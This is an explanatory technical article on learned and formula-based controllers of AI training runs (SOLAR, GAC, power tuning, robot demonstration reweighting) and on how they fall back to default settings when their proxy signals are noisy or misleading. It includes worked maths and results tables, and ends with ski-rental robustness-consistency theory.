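# How learned controllers of AI training can fall back safely when their signals are weak or misleading

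## Training-time controllers and the signals that guide them

A training-time controller is a rule or a learned model that changes the settings of an AI training run while the run is under way. It might change the size of each update, the mixture of data, the weight on each of several objectives or the strength of a reward. Engineers normally fix these settings before a run starts, often by copying a schedule that worked last time, whereas a controller can respond to what happens during the run. But the quantity engineers care about, such as the quality of the finished model, can be measured only at the end or takes too many resources to check often. The controller therefore has to use a measurement that is easier to obtain, called its proxy signal, or proxy. The quantity the proxy stands in for is called the target.

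A proxy can be uninformative, meaning its value is almost unrelated to the target, or misleading, meaning it points away from the target. In both cases, the usual remedy is to fall back to the default, which is whatever the run would do without the proxy, such as following a fixed schedule or sampling equally from all data sources. The run can return to the default gradually or switch to it all at once.

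### The control loop

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training needs a loss, which measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew. An optimizer moves every parameter a little way against the gradient, takes a new batch and repeats this thousands of times. In its simplest form the update is

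θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t) · g(t)

where θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, or step size. If η is too small, training crawls. If it is too large, the loss jumps about or diverges, which means it grows until the run is useless. The gradient is also noisy, because each batch is a small random sample of the data. Engineers keep some examples out of training altogether, and the loss on those, the validation loss, shows whether the network has learned anything that carries over to new cases.

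An early learned controller for η came from Google. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Learning an Adaptive Learning Rate Schedule*, used a small neural network that acted every ten training steps. Its inputs were:

- the current training loss and validation loss
- the variance of the trained network's predictions, and of the changes in those predictions
- the mean and variance of the weights in the trained network's last layer
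- the previous learning rate

Xu and colleagues' controller produced a factor that multiplied the previous learning rate. They did not have it output the rate directly, because useful rates can be as small as a millionth and differ between datasets.

The new rate affects the next ten steps, which change the losses and variances that the controller reads before it acts again. The controller's evidence therefore depends partly on its own earlier actions.

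Xu and colleagues trained this controller by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Each trial was a complete run of 1,000 steps. The target was the final validation loss, but the reward came from a proxy, the validation loss at each step. They found that step-by-step rewards worked better than a single reward at the end, which gives little clue as to which of a hundred rate changes helped.

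The controller's best result was on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where it raised a residual network's test accuracy to 81.8 percent, from 74.0 percent with the best of 48 conventional schedules. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the same type of network gained almost nothing (91.88 against 91.92 percent). The networks were small and the runs short, so these results are weak evidence about large-scale training. The design also has a weakness, because it uses the default learning rate only at the first step. Each later step multiplies the previous rate by a new factor, so a series of bad factors compounds and nothing pulls the rate back.

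Training is harder to control when changes take time to show their effects. In *AI Training Manager*, Rao and Advani (2026) used a large language model as the controller. It received regular measurements from a run and proposed changes, and a guard, in this case a fixed program, rejected any change outside preset limits. One experiment trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. When Rao and Advani removed the controller's record of its own earlier changes, it intervened at all 24 opportunities, compared with an average of 14 when it had the record. It kept cutting exploration and raising the collision penalty before the effects of earlier changes could show. The arm's safe success rate was 0.656, against an average of 0.764 with the record. The size of the gap is uncertain because there was only one run without the record and three with it, but the mechanism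 is familiar from any control system with a lag.

### How language models train

Language models are trained in several stages, and controllers can act in each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Researchers often report the result as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

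Supervised fine-tuning comes afterwards. It uses the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of good example answers, so the model learns to imitate them.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself. The model is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible answers. Each answer sampled from it during training is a rollout. A program may score the rollout, for example by checking the answer to a maths problem, or the score may come from a reward model, a separate model trained on people's preferences between answers.

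The update usually uses an advantage instead of the raw reward. Many methods compute the advantage by comparing each rollout's reward with the rewards of other rollouts for the same question. Suppose the policy writes eight answers, two right with reward 1 and six wrong with reward 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Many methods then divide these values by the spread of the rewards. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

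Most setups also include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference policy as it is trained to increase reward. The reference policy is typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the current policy and its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the current policy's own answers. It is zero if the two policies agree exactly.

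### Where the controller's rule comes from

Some controllers learn their rule from earlier training runs and then apply it unchanged. Others adapt during the run they are controlling. A third kind learns nothing and feeds live estimates into a fixed formula.

*SOLAR* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same learning-rate controller in both learned forms, online and frozen. The controller multiplies the rate from an ordinary schedule by a factor between about 0.27 and 3.7, separately for each block of parameters. The factor always applies to the schedule's current value, so one bad choice does not carry over into the next rate. The online version learns by reinforcement learning during the pretraining run it is meant to improve. The frozen version learns on five runs of a 60-million-parameter model, then adjusts the learning rates of larger models without further learning.

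On a 130-million-parameter model, the online and frozen versions performed about equally well, with average perplexities of 22.86 and 22.76, against 24.50 for the plain schedule. With a different optimizer from the one used in the controller's training, the online version reached 21.99, while the frozen version scored 22.49, hardly better than the schedule's 22.55. A frozen controller seems to lose much of its value when a new run differs from the ones it was trained on, though here it did no worse than the schedule.

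The formula-based example, *GAC* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), mixes supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by minimising a weighted sum of their losses. A formula resets the weight during training according to how noisy each side appears and how much the two disagree. Calculating these quantities exactly would require a lot of gradient computation at every step, so *GAC* uses proxies, such as the spread of the advantages in a batch for noise in the reinforcement-learning gradient. At 50 checkpoints, this proxy had a correlation of 0.82 with the quantity it replaces. In the main runs, the weight on supervised fine-tuning started near 0.85 and fell to about 0.15.

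Results about a fixed formula matter for learned controllers because both sit in the same loop and depend on the link between proxy and target. If that link is broken, it is broken for any rule that reads the proxy. Faults are also easier to diagnose in a formula, since a researcher can corrupt one input and trace the effects. In a learned controller, those effects are hard to separate from the effects of poor learning. A formula's success with a proxy is weaker evidence about learned controllers than its failure, because a learned controller can respond oddly to readings unlike those in its training and so may not do as well with the same proxy.

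### Three ways a proxy fails

The simplest failure is noise that has nothing to do with the target. Hu and colleagues tested this by feeding their formula a constant, shuffled values, or random numbers between 0 and 1. Accuracy on competition maths problems dropped by 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points, and large jumps in the mixing weight rose from 3 percent to between 7 and 11 percent. The damage was moderate, probably because GAC also smooths the weight, blends it with a preset schedule and caps each change at 0.01. Averaging over more readings helps if there is a real signal beneath the noise, but otherwise it only makes the result steadier without making it informative.

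A proxy can also be systematically wrong, even when it is perfectly precise. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied controllers that choose the learning rate giving the lowest loss at the next step. The loss can be pictured as a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. A high learning rate makes the parameters bounce between the sides, which keeps the loss up, but it also moves them along the floor. Cutting the rate stops the bouncing, so the loss falls at once, but progress along the floor nearly stops too.

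Wu and colleagues worked this out on a simple mathematical problem with 1,000 dimensions, where they could calculate the expected next-step loss exactly, so the controller's proxy had no measurement noise. After 250 steps, the greedy, step-by-step choice ended with a loss of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed setting and 4.25 for a schedule chosen for its final result. They saw the same pattern in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A schedule tuned for the first 100 steps left the training loss at step 20,000 more than a thousand times higher than a schedule tuned for the whole run. When they removed the randomness from the mathematical problem, the greedy choice became optimal, so this proxy is sound in some settings but badly biased in the ones that matter for most training.

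A proxy can also start out sound and become misleading because training optimises against it. Rao and Advani created this situation by training a small language model on only 2,000 short stories. At first the training and validation losses fell together, so training loss was a fair guide to how well the model handled new stories. But the model kept fitting its 2,000 stories, and by the end of 10,000 steps the training loss had fallen to 0.118 while the validation loss had risen to 1.971. With 20,000 stories, the same recipe ended with a validation loss of 0.663. A controller relying on training loss would have received its best readings when the model was doing worst on new stories, and a single early check of the proxy would not have revealed the problem.

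### Performance as the proxy gets worse

One way to compare controllers is to plot how well training turns out against the quality of the proxy, from perfect through useless to actively misleading. The default's performance is a flat line because it does not depend on the proxy. A controller degrades gracefully if its curve slopes down smoothly towards that line as the proxy worsens and never falls far below it.

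Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, survey the theory of algorithms that use fallible predictions. They note that a method with a fixed level of trust in its predictions may have a worse worst case than the best method without predictions. The size of the prediction error is also unknown while the algorithm is running, and the same is true of the error in a controller's signals during training.

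*Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) describes brittleness as a sharp fall towards the worst-case guarantee after even small prediction errors. A trading problem analysed in *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (Benomar, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this. A trader sees prices one at a time, must accept exactly one, and has a prediction of the highest price to come. An earlier algorithm accepts the first price above a threshold that depends on the prediction. If prices range from 1 to 100 and the algorithm is set to guarantee a twentieth of the best price, the threshold is about 7.4 for a prediction just under 20, but jumps to 20 for a prediction of 20. If the prediction is 20 and the true maximum is 19.99, the trader turns down every price and ends with the minimum payoff of 1, even though the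 prediction was off by only 0.01. Benomar and colleagues remove the jump by letting the threshold rise steadily, and they keep the same guarantees for perfect and for worthless predictions.

For real training runs there are only scattered points on such curves. SOLAR supplies several for the 130-million-parameter model, because Shang and colleagues took information away from the controller in stages:

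| What set the learning rate | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| SOLAR with all ten measurements | 22.79 |
| SOLAR with four run-wide measurements | 23.11 |
| SOLAR with six measurements per parameter block | 23.57 |
| Default (cosine schedule) | 24.52 |
| Random factors around the same schedule | 25.21 |

Performance degrades fairly gracefully as the controller gets less information. With no information, the run ends 0.69 worse than the default because random factors do harm. Limits on the factor contain that harm, but a true fallback would set the factor to one and leave the schedule unchanged.

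A version that multiplied its own previous rate, much as the 2019 controller did, ended at a perplexity of 27.09 even with live measurements. In one stress run with wider limits, its rate drifted to an average of 5.7 times the scheduled rate, and perplexity ended at 79.58. The loss never spiked, so a guard based on loss spikes would not have caught the drift.

SOLAR's gain also depends on which schedule it is compared with. Another standard schedule, which holds the rate steady and drops it near the end, reached 23.96 on the same test. Against that schedule, SOLAR's gain is 1.17 instead of 1.73.

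A fallback is also only as safe as the default it returns to. When Shang and colleagues doubled the peak learning rate of the cosine schedule, the run without a controller diverged after about 4,100 of its 20,000 updates. With the same schedule, the frozen controller lowered the rate in most of its actions, and the run finished at 22.68. Falling back to the default would have returned that run to the schedule that had diverged without a controller. Finding a sound default can also take a long time. The search for good base settings took 14 hours for the 130-million-parameter model and about 228 hours for the one-billion-parameter model.

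## Weighting a signal by its reliability

A controller can fall back gradually by multiplying each proxy reading by a weight between zero and one. At zero the run follows the default, and at one the controller follows the proxy fully. The best weight depends on how noisy the proxy is, and a short calculation gives it exactly in a simple case.

### The best weight for a noisy proxy

Suppose the best value of a setting differs from the default by an amount d, which averages zero over many occasions and has variance T. The proxy gives a reading p = d + e, where e is noise that averages zero, has variance S and is unrelated to d. The controller moves the setting by w·p, so its expected squared error is

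E[(w·p − d)²] = (1 − w)²·T + w²·S

The first term is the error from moving too little, and the second is the error from following noise. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives −2(1 − w)T + 2wS = 0, and so

w* = T / (T + S)

The error at this weight is TS/(T + S), which is always below the default's error, T. As the noise grows, the weight falls towards zero and the error rises towards T.

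If T = 1 and S = 9, the best weight is 0.1 and the expected squared error is 0.9, compared with 1 for the default and 9 for a controller that follows the proxy fully. Underestimating S can more than erase this small gain over the default. A controller that wrongly assumes S = 1 uses a weight of 0.5, and its error is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5, two and a half times the default's.

The error exceeds the default's once the weight is more than twice the best one. Here that means a weight above 0.2, which a controller would choose if it estimated the noise variance at less than 4. Overestimating the noise is safer. A controller that assumes S = 99 uses a weight of 0.01 and has an error of about 0.98, which loses most of the gain but is still no worse than the default. An engineer who is unsure how noisy a proxy is should therefore choose a high estimate of the noise.

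The rule also assumes that the noise averages zero. A constant offset b in the proxy adds w²b² to the error, so it acts like extra noise and lowers the best weight. If the proxy points the wrong way, with p = −d + e, every positive weight is harmful, but T/(T + S) stays the same because it contains only variances.

### Mixing two noisy gradients

GAC, the method that mixes supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, applies the same reasoning to two gradients. Hu and colleagues start from a desired ratio α, the share that the supervised gradient would have if neither gradient contained noise. The actual gradients are noisy, so the best share to use in practice, μ, may differ from α. The expected squared distance between the mixed gradient and the desired one is

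E(μ) = (μ − α)²·Δ² + μ²·σs² + (1 − μ)²·σr²

Here Δ² is the disagreement, the squared distance between the two noise-free gradients, and σs² and σr² are the noise variances of the supervised and reinforcement-learning gradients. The first term is the cost of leaving the desired ratio. The other two are the noise that each side lets in. Minimising the sum gives

μ* = (α·Δ² + σr²) / (Δ² + σs² + σr²)

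With α = 0.5, Δ² = 1 and σs² = 0.5, the supervised weight is 0.5 when σr² is 0.5. If σr² rises to 4, the weight rises to 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82, and training relies more on the worked examples until the rewards become less noisy.

If the two gradients agree almost completely, the mixing ratio hardly affects the direction of the update, so the formula minimises noise by weighting each gradient in inverse proportion to its variance. If they disagree strongly compared with the noise, the weight returns to α, the engineer's preferred ratio. Very high noise in the reinforcement-learning gradient alone pushes the weight towards 1. But if both gradients become very noisy together, the weight depends only on the ratio of their variances, not on α. GAC's formula therefore falls back mainly to whichever gradient appears less noisy. Disagreement returned the weight to α in under 7 percent of steps.

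GAC also adjusts α during the run, keeping it between 0.1 and 0.95. It raises α when the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is more than 10 percent above a target of 0.02, and lowers α when the divergence is more than 10 percent below the target.

GAC estimates the three quantities in the formula from numbers that training already produces:

- For noise in the reinforcement-learning gradient, it uses the spread of the advantages across a batch, since each advantage multiplies its answer's gradient.
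- For noise in the supervised gradient, it uses the variance of the per-token loss across examples, leaving out the highest and lowest tenth.
- For disagreement, it compares the coefficients with which the two losses push each token's probability up or down. It rescales both sets to the same mean and spread, then averages the squared differences.

On maths problems, the proxies for supervised noise and disagreement had correlations of 0.76 and 0.84 with the quantities they replace, about as high as for reinforcement-learning noise. On science questions, all three correlations were a little lower, from 0.71 to 0.78. These correlations are fairly strong, but they don't measure whether the proxies have the right scale, which matters because the formula adds the three quantities together. If the first proxy were always eight times too high, its correlation would be unchanged, but the weight in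 the example above would be 0.82 instead of 0.5. The disagreement proxy is also limited in size, because the average squared difference between two standardised sets of numbers is about 2 when they are unrelated and cannot go much above 4. It may therefore never reach the limit in which disagreement outweighs everything else.

### Smoothing, blending and capping

GAC does not use μ* directly. At each step it computes

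smoothed = 0.99 · previous weight + 0.01 · μ*

blended = 0.5 · preset schedule + 0.5 · smoothed

and then moves the weight towards the blended value by at most 0.01.

Smoothing limits the effect of brief noise, since one extreme value of μ* shifts the smoothed weight by only 1 percent of the gap. It does little about a persistent error, because the average eventually settles on the wrong value. Blending is meant to limit persistent errors by keeping part of the weight on the schedule however long the proxies stay wrong, and it can do so while adding little error when they are right. In the earlier example with T = 1 and S = 9, halving the mistaken weight of 0.5 cuts the error from 2.5 to about 1.13, while halving the correct weight of 0.1 raises it only from 0.9 to about 0.93.

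The cap limits how fast the supervised weight can change, whatever the cause. Moving the weight from 0.85 to 0.15 takes at least 70 updates, which reduces the damage from a fault but also delays a correction that the run needs. On AMC, a set of competition maths problems, the full method scored 67.2 percent. Accuracy fell to 64.7 percent without the cap, 65.4 without smoothing and 66.1 without the schedule. Doubling the cap to 0.02 gave 65.9 percent, and tightening it to 0.003 gave 66.6.

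As Hu and colleagues print them, these equations give the formula's value, μ*, puzzlingly little influence. The smoothed value is 99 percent the previous weight, which the schedule has already pulled towards its own value. If the schedule and μ* both hold steady, the weight settles at about 99 percent schedule and 1 percent μ*. With the schedule at 0.5 and μ* at 0.82, the weight would settle at 0.503.

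That does not fit the results well. When Hu and colleagues replaced the schedule with a constant 0.1 or 0.9, accuracy was still 66.8 and 66.9 percent, respectively. The printed equations would have kept the mixture close to those constants, but an ordinary constant mixture, with a supervised weight of 0.58, reached only 62.1 percent. The code probably gives the live formula more influence than the equations do. Anyone rebuilding GAC should check this first, because it determines how much influence a bad proxy can have.

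### GAC with a corrupted proxy

Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 5,000 worked examples and 20,000 reinforcement-learning questions. The table compares their runs with corrupted proxies to runs that use no live noise estimates. Results are means and standard deviations over three random seeds.

| Run | AMC accuracy (%) | Steps with a large weight shift |
|---|---|---|
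| Best possible weight, known in advance | 67.8 ± 0.3 | not given |
| Full GAC | 67.2 ± 0.4 | 3% |
| Reinforcement-learning noise fixed at 1 | 65.5 ± 0.7 | 7% |
| Disagreement values shuffled | 65.1 ± 0.8 | 9% |
| Disagreement replaced by random numbers | 64.8 ± 0.9 | 11% |
| CHORD, a fixed schedule | 62.5 ± 0.6 | not given |
| Constant mixture | 62.1 ± 0.8 | 11% |

With one bad proxy, GAC loses up to half of its lead over the constant mixture but stays 2.7 to 3.4 points above it. CHORD is the fairer comparison because, like full GAC, it down-weights the supervised loss on tokens to which the model assigns very high or very low probability. GAC with a bad proxy still beats CHORD by 2.3 to 3.0 points.

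That is encouraging, but each run corrupted only one of the three inputs, so the results don't show how well GAC would perform if every proxy became useless at once. It is also unclear how much of the remaining lead comes from GAC's own schedule, because the tests of the blend gave the live part a share between 0.3 and 1 and never ran the schedule alone.

The results also come from only three seeds, which is enough to suggest that corruption hurts but not to rank the three kinds of corruption. With a constant weight, the run with smoothing scored 0.2 points higher than the run without. Smoothing cannot change a constant weight, so this gap gives a sense of the chance variation.

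The large-shift column is less trustworthy than the accuracies. It counts changes of more than 0.02 in the weight, which should be impossible with a cap of 0.01 per step, and it lists 11 percent for a mixture that is supposed to be constant. The column may be counting something other than step-to-step changes in the weight actually used.

GAC also outscored HPT, the strongest rival method on both tests, on a set of programming problems (78.8 percent to 76.0) and on graduate-level science questions (43.5 percent to 40.4). On AMC, its lead over HPT was 2.2 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 3.8 at 7 billion and 3.3 at 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter version still scored 65.8 without the token feature that GAC borrows from CHORD, so most of the gain seems to come from the controller.

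The most direct sign that a changing weight helps is that GAC avoided a collapse that occurred with the constant mixture. In two of the constant mixture's three runs, the policy's answers suddenly lost their variety between steps 280 and 320, and accuracy fell by 4.2 points. GAC raised its supervised weight from 0.52 to 0.67 when noise in the reinforcement-learning gradient jumped at the same stage.

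### When the noise estimate is wrong

GAC allows for noisy gradients, but it treats its estimates of that noise as accurate. Hu and colleagues' stability analysis assumes that the proxies are right on average, which they say does not hold exactly in practice.

The paper's error formula can be used to calculate how much a bad estimate increases the error. Suppose α = 0.5, Δ² = 1 and σs² = 0.5 as before, but the true reinforcement-learning noise is 4 while the proxy gives zero. The supervised weight drops to 0.33 when it should be 0.82, and the expected squared error is 1.86, compared with 0.57 at the right weight. A controller that ignored the proxy and stayed at α would have done better, with an error of 1.13.

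The proxy does not distinguish an empty signal from a clean one. If every answer to a question receives the same reward, all the advantages are zero, and so is their spread. A batch of such questions gives the policy nothing to learn from its rewards, yet the formula treats that side as free of noise and increases its share.

Hu and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem. Their formula assumes that the noise in the two gradients is independent, and they derived a more general version that includes the covariance. But their covariance estimates were erratic, with a standard deviation more than 80 percent of the mean. Including the covariance raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is within the variation between seeds, and tripled the reported share of large shifts to 9 percent, so they left it out. The same caution could apply to the other inputs, with each estimate pulled towards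 a safe fixed value when there is too little evidence behind it. For reinforcement-learning noise, the safe value would be high.

### Power tuning

GAC does not check the proxies against the target during training. A method from statistics makes this comparison using a small number of gold labels, which are trusted measurements of the target.

Prediction-powered inference estimates a quantity such as an average from n examples with gold labels, a much larger number N without them, and a model's predictions for all of them. The original method gave these predictions full weight, which can make it less efficient than using the labels alone when the model is weak. In one example in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), with a deliberately weak model of deforestation, the method needed 40 labelled points to reach a conclusion that required only 35 using labels alone.

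Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight λ, which they call power tuning. If Y is the gold label and f the prediction, the estimate of the average is

mean of Y on labelled data + λ · (mean of f on unlabelled data − mean of f on labelled data)

The two means of f have the same expected value, provided both sets of examples come from the same population. The bracket therefore averages zero, and a fixed λ cannot bias the estimate, however poor the predictions are. It changes only the variance, which is lowest at

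λ* = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(f))

Useless predictions have no covariance with the labels, so λ* is zero and the estimate is the plain average of the gold labels. If f is Y plus independent noise and N is very large, λ* becomes T/(T + S), which is the simple rule again, except that T is now the variance of the labels.

Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated this case with T = 1 and noise whose standard deviation was 0.1, 1 or 2. The best weights are about 0.99, 0.5 and 0.2. At the lowest noise level, their tuned method behaved like one that gives the predictions full weight, and at the highest, like one that uses only labels. At the middle level, it clearly outperformed both.

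Because λ* is based on a covariance, it is negative when predictions run opposite to the labels. The method can therefore also extract information from a consistently misleading proxy. For estimates more complicated than an average, a negative weight can make the calculation unstable. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest limiting λ to between 0 and 1 in such cases, so that the method ignores a misleading proxy.

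The same ratio appears in reinforcement learning. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) uses it to decide how strongly simulator data should affect learning from real experience. If C is the covariance between the real and simulated quantities and D measures the variance on the simulated side, the best weight is C/D. This weight lowers the variance of the update in proportion to C²/D. When C is zero, the weight is also zero, and the system learns from real data alone.

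*Joint Training of Multi-Token Prediction in Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Coefficient Calibration* (2026) similarly weighs benefit against noise when a language model learns to predict several tokens ahead as an extra objective during reinforcement learning. One proxy measures how well the extra objective's gradient aligns with the main one, and another measures the variance it adds. The alignment proxy fell from positive values to near zero late in training, while the variance proxy settled at around 0.25. By then the extra objective added noise and hardly any benefit, so its best weight was close to zero, and a weight fixed early in the run would have been too high.

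### The cost of estimating the weight

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe power tuning as essentially never worse than using labels alone, but their proof covers only the limit as the number of labels goes to infinity. With few labels, the estimated covariance is noisy, so useless predictions get a small random weight instead of none.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the price. If labels and predictions follow normal distributions and the predictions are useless, power tuning multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + 1/(n − 1). With 20 labels that is an increase of about 5 percent. To beat labels alone, the correlation between predictions and labels must exceed

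1 / √(n − 2)

which is about 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. A common safeguard uses one half of the labels to choose the weight and the other half to form the estimate, then swaps them. This avoids bias but raises the threshold for 20 labels to about 0.35.

Real data can require more labels than the formula for normally distributed data predicts. On a set of protein measurements whose predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the labels, that formula would put the break-even point at four labels. Mani and colleagues found that power tuning helped only with at least about 10 labels, or about 20 with the split. They also showed that, without the split, the usual error bars are always narrower than those from labels alone, even where the true error is larger. A controller that used those error bars to check its weighting would always register the proxy as helpful.

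Mani and colleagues note that their argument also applies to gradient estimates, which makes it relevant to training. A controller would probably have few usable labels, since the link between proxy and target can change during a run and old labels soon stop describing it. Even so, a useless proxy does less harm here than in the simple example, where a wrong assumption about the noise made the error two and a half times the default's, because power tuning measures reliability against the target and its mistakes shrink as labels accumulate.

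### Weighting robot demonstrations

In robot learning, a similar weight can set how much each recorded demonstration counts. Standard supervised fine-tuning gives every sample a weight of 1. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights without using rewards. It trains a scorer that is given a situation and a short sequence of actions, and must pick out the image the camera recorded afterwards from a pool that also contains images from other samples. If the scorer finds the right image easily, the actions had a recognisable result, and the sample gets more weight.

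The weight depends on how far the scorer beats random guessing. If r is the probability it gives the right image divided by the probability under a uniform guess, then

weight = r^(1/β), limited to between 0.25 and 4

where β controls how strongly the weights react. A scorer that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly, so r = 1 and the weight is 1, the default. Samples with no later image also get a weight of 1. With 100 candidates, a uniform guess gives each image a probability of 0.01. If the scorer gives the right one 0.08, then r = 8, and the weight is 4 at the starting value of β = 1.5 but only 2 at β = 3.

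Early in training, a scorer may be confidently wrong, which would produce large, unjustified weights. The controller therefore tracks how often the scorer ranks the right image first. When a running average of this accuracy is below 5 percent, the controller raises β by 1 percent at each check, along with a temperature that flattens the scorer's probabilities. Both changes bring the weights closer to 1. When accuracy exceeds 35 percent and the right image outscores the others by a clear margin, the controller lowers both by 0.5 percent per check. Otherwise, it leaves them unchanged.

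This fallback is slow and incomplete. Raising β from 1.5 to its upper limit of 3 takes about 70 checks, and even at 3, a sufficiently confident scorer can produce a weight of 4. The fixed limits on the weight have to restrict the effect of any errors the controller misses.

Zhang and colleagues removed these protections one at a time and tested the robots on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks:

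| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 55.6 |
| All weights equal to 1 (default) | 54.3 |
| Without the controller | 51.9 |
| Without limits on the weights | 49.1 |

Without either protection, reweighting did worse than the default. Each figure comes from 1,200 trials, so chance alone could easily produce differences of about 2 points. The drop without limits is too large to be due to chance, but the full method's 1.3-point gain could be, and the 2.4-point shortfall without the controller is also uncertain. Removing the controller also stopped the gradual introduction of harder images into the pool, so softening may account for only part of the controller's effect.

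The benefit was much clearer on bad data. Zhang and colleagues added noise to 30 percent of the demonstrations, cut 25 percent short and paired 20 percent with the wrong instructions. This corruption lowered success on RoboCasa by 17.8 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 9.8 with reweighting. On LIBERO, an easier set of simulated tasks, reweighting scored half a point less than ordinary fine-tuning on clean data but 5.6 points more on corrupted data. In 240 trials on real robots, a single policy trained on data from all the robots and simulators succeeded 63.8 percent of the time with reweighting and 50.0 percent without.

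These tests damaged the demonstrations but left the scorer intact, so they show how much a working proxy helps, and less about how the method copes when the proxy fails. The controller's measure of reliability also checks only whether the scorer can recognise what followed an action, not whether the action was good. If a robot knocks over a cup, the result is easy to recognise, so the scorer could identify it correctly. Its accuracy would then rise, and the controller would sharpen weights that favour the mistake.

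## Guarantees when predictions may be wrong

The weights in the last section depend on an estimate of how reliable the proxy is. The theory of algorithms with predictions, from computer science, limits the damage from any prediction without assuming anything about how often predictions are right.

The theory deals with online algorithms, which must act before they have seen all their input, much as a controller must act before a run ends. Their usual measure is the competitive ratio, the worst-case ratio of the algorithm's cost to the lowest cost possible with hindsight. Consistency is the competitive ratio when the prediction is perfect, and robustness is the competitive ratio when the prediction may be arbitrarily wrong. Smoothness describes how the ratio changes as the prediction error grows. Graceful degradation requires both smoothness and a robustness close to the default's competitive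 ratio.

### Ski rental

The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, and doesn't know how many days she will ski. If she knew, she would pay the number of days or b, whichever is smaller. Without a forecast, her best fixed rule is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b. At worst, she then pays 2b − 1 when b would have been enough, which is a ratio of just under 2.

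*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 paper) adds a forecast of the number of days. A skier who follows it buys on the first day if the forecast is at least b, and otherwise rents all season. Her ratio is 1 if the forecast is perfect, but it has no upper limit if the forecast is wrong. For example, if skis cost 10, the forecast is 5 days and the season lasts 100, she pays 100 instead of 10, and in a season of 1,000 days she would pay 1,000.

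Kumar and colleagues' remedy uses a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust:

- If the forecast is at least b, buy at the start of day λb.
- If the forecast is below b, buy at the start of day b/λ.

The rule rounds both buying days up to whole numbers and has a consistency of 1 + λ and a robustness of 1 + 1/λ. When a long forecast is right, the skier pays at most λb in rent plus b for the skis, while the best possible cost is b. When it is wrong, the worst case is that the season ends on the day she buys, so she has paid about λb + b when λb would have been enough, a ratio of 1 + 1/λ. A wrong short forecast can lead to the same ratio, since she may pay b/λ in rent before buying for b.

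With λ = 0.5, the bounds are 1.5 and 3. The table shows a good and a bad forecast for a 100-day season in which buying skis costs 10, so the lowest possible total cost is 10.

| Strategy | Cost if the forecast is 100 days | Cost if the forecast is 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the forecast | 10 | 100 |
| Trust rule with λ = 0.5 | 14 | 29 |
| Ignore the forecast | 19 | 19 |

Under the trust rule, a skier with the good forecast rents for four days and buys on day 5. With the bad forecast, she rents for 19 days and buys on day 20. The ratios are 1.4 and 2.9, both just within the bounds. She still pays 10 more with the bad forecast than if she had ignored it. A robustness of 3 limits the harm, but it is still worse than the default's ratio of 2. Only λ = 1 restores that ratio, and it gives up all the guaranteed benefit of a good forecast.

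A smaller λ improves consistency but weakens robustness. At λ = 0.1 the consistency bound is 1.1 and the robustness bound is 11, while at λ = 0.9 they are 1.9 and about 2.1. Choosing the buying day at random improves both bounds on average. When skis are expensive compared with a day's rent, Kumar and colleagues' randomised rule with λ = 0.5 has a consistency of about 1.27 and a robustness of about 2.54.

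In *Algorithms with Predictions*, Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020) suggest a small λ for people who are highly confident in their predictions and a larger one for people who want to avoid risk. *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (2022) shows how to tune λ from experience over a series of similar problems. That could suit a team that runs many short training jobs, but a single long pretraining run gives only one final result to learn from.

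### Why consistency and robustness conflict

*Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that every deterministic rule for ski rental faces this trade-off. Suppose skis cost 10 and a rule guarantees a ratio of 1.4 when its advice is correct. In a 15-day season with correct advice, the skier can spend at most 14, so she has to buy by day 5. Now suppose she gets the same advice, but the season ends on the day she buys. If that is day 5, she has paid 14 when renting would have cost 5, a ratio of 2.8. If she bought earlier, the ratio is even higher.

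The skier cannot tell the two seasons apart until she has bought the skis. More detailed advice would not help, because she still would not know whether to believe it. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) proves that the randomised trade-off is also optimal. The same argument applies to buying energy at changing prices. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026) shows that a buyer who wants to do nearly as well as good advice allows must buy a lot early, which is costly if the advice is wrong.

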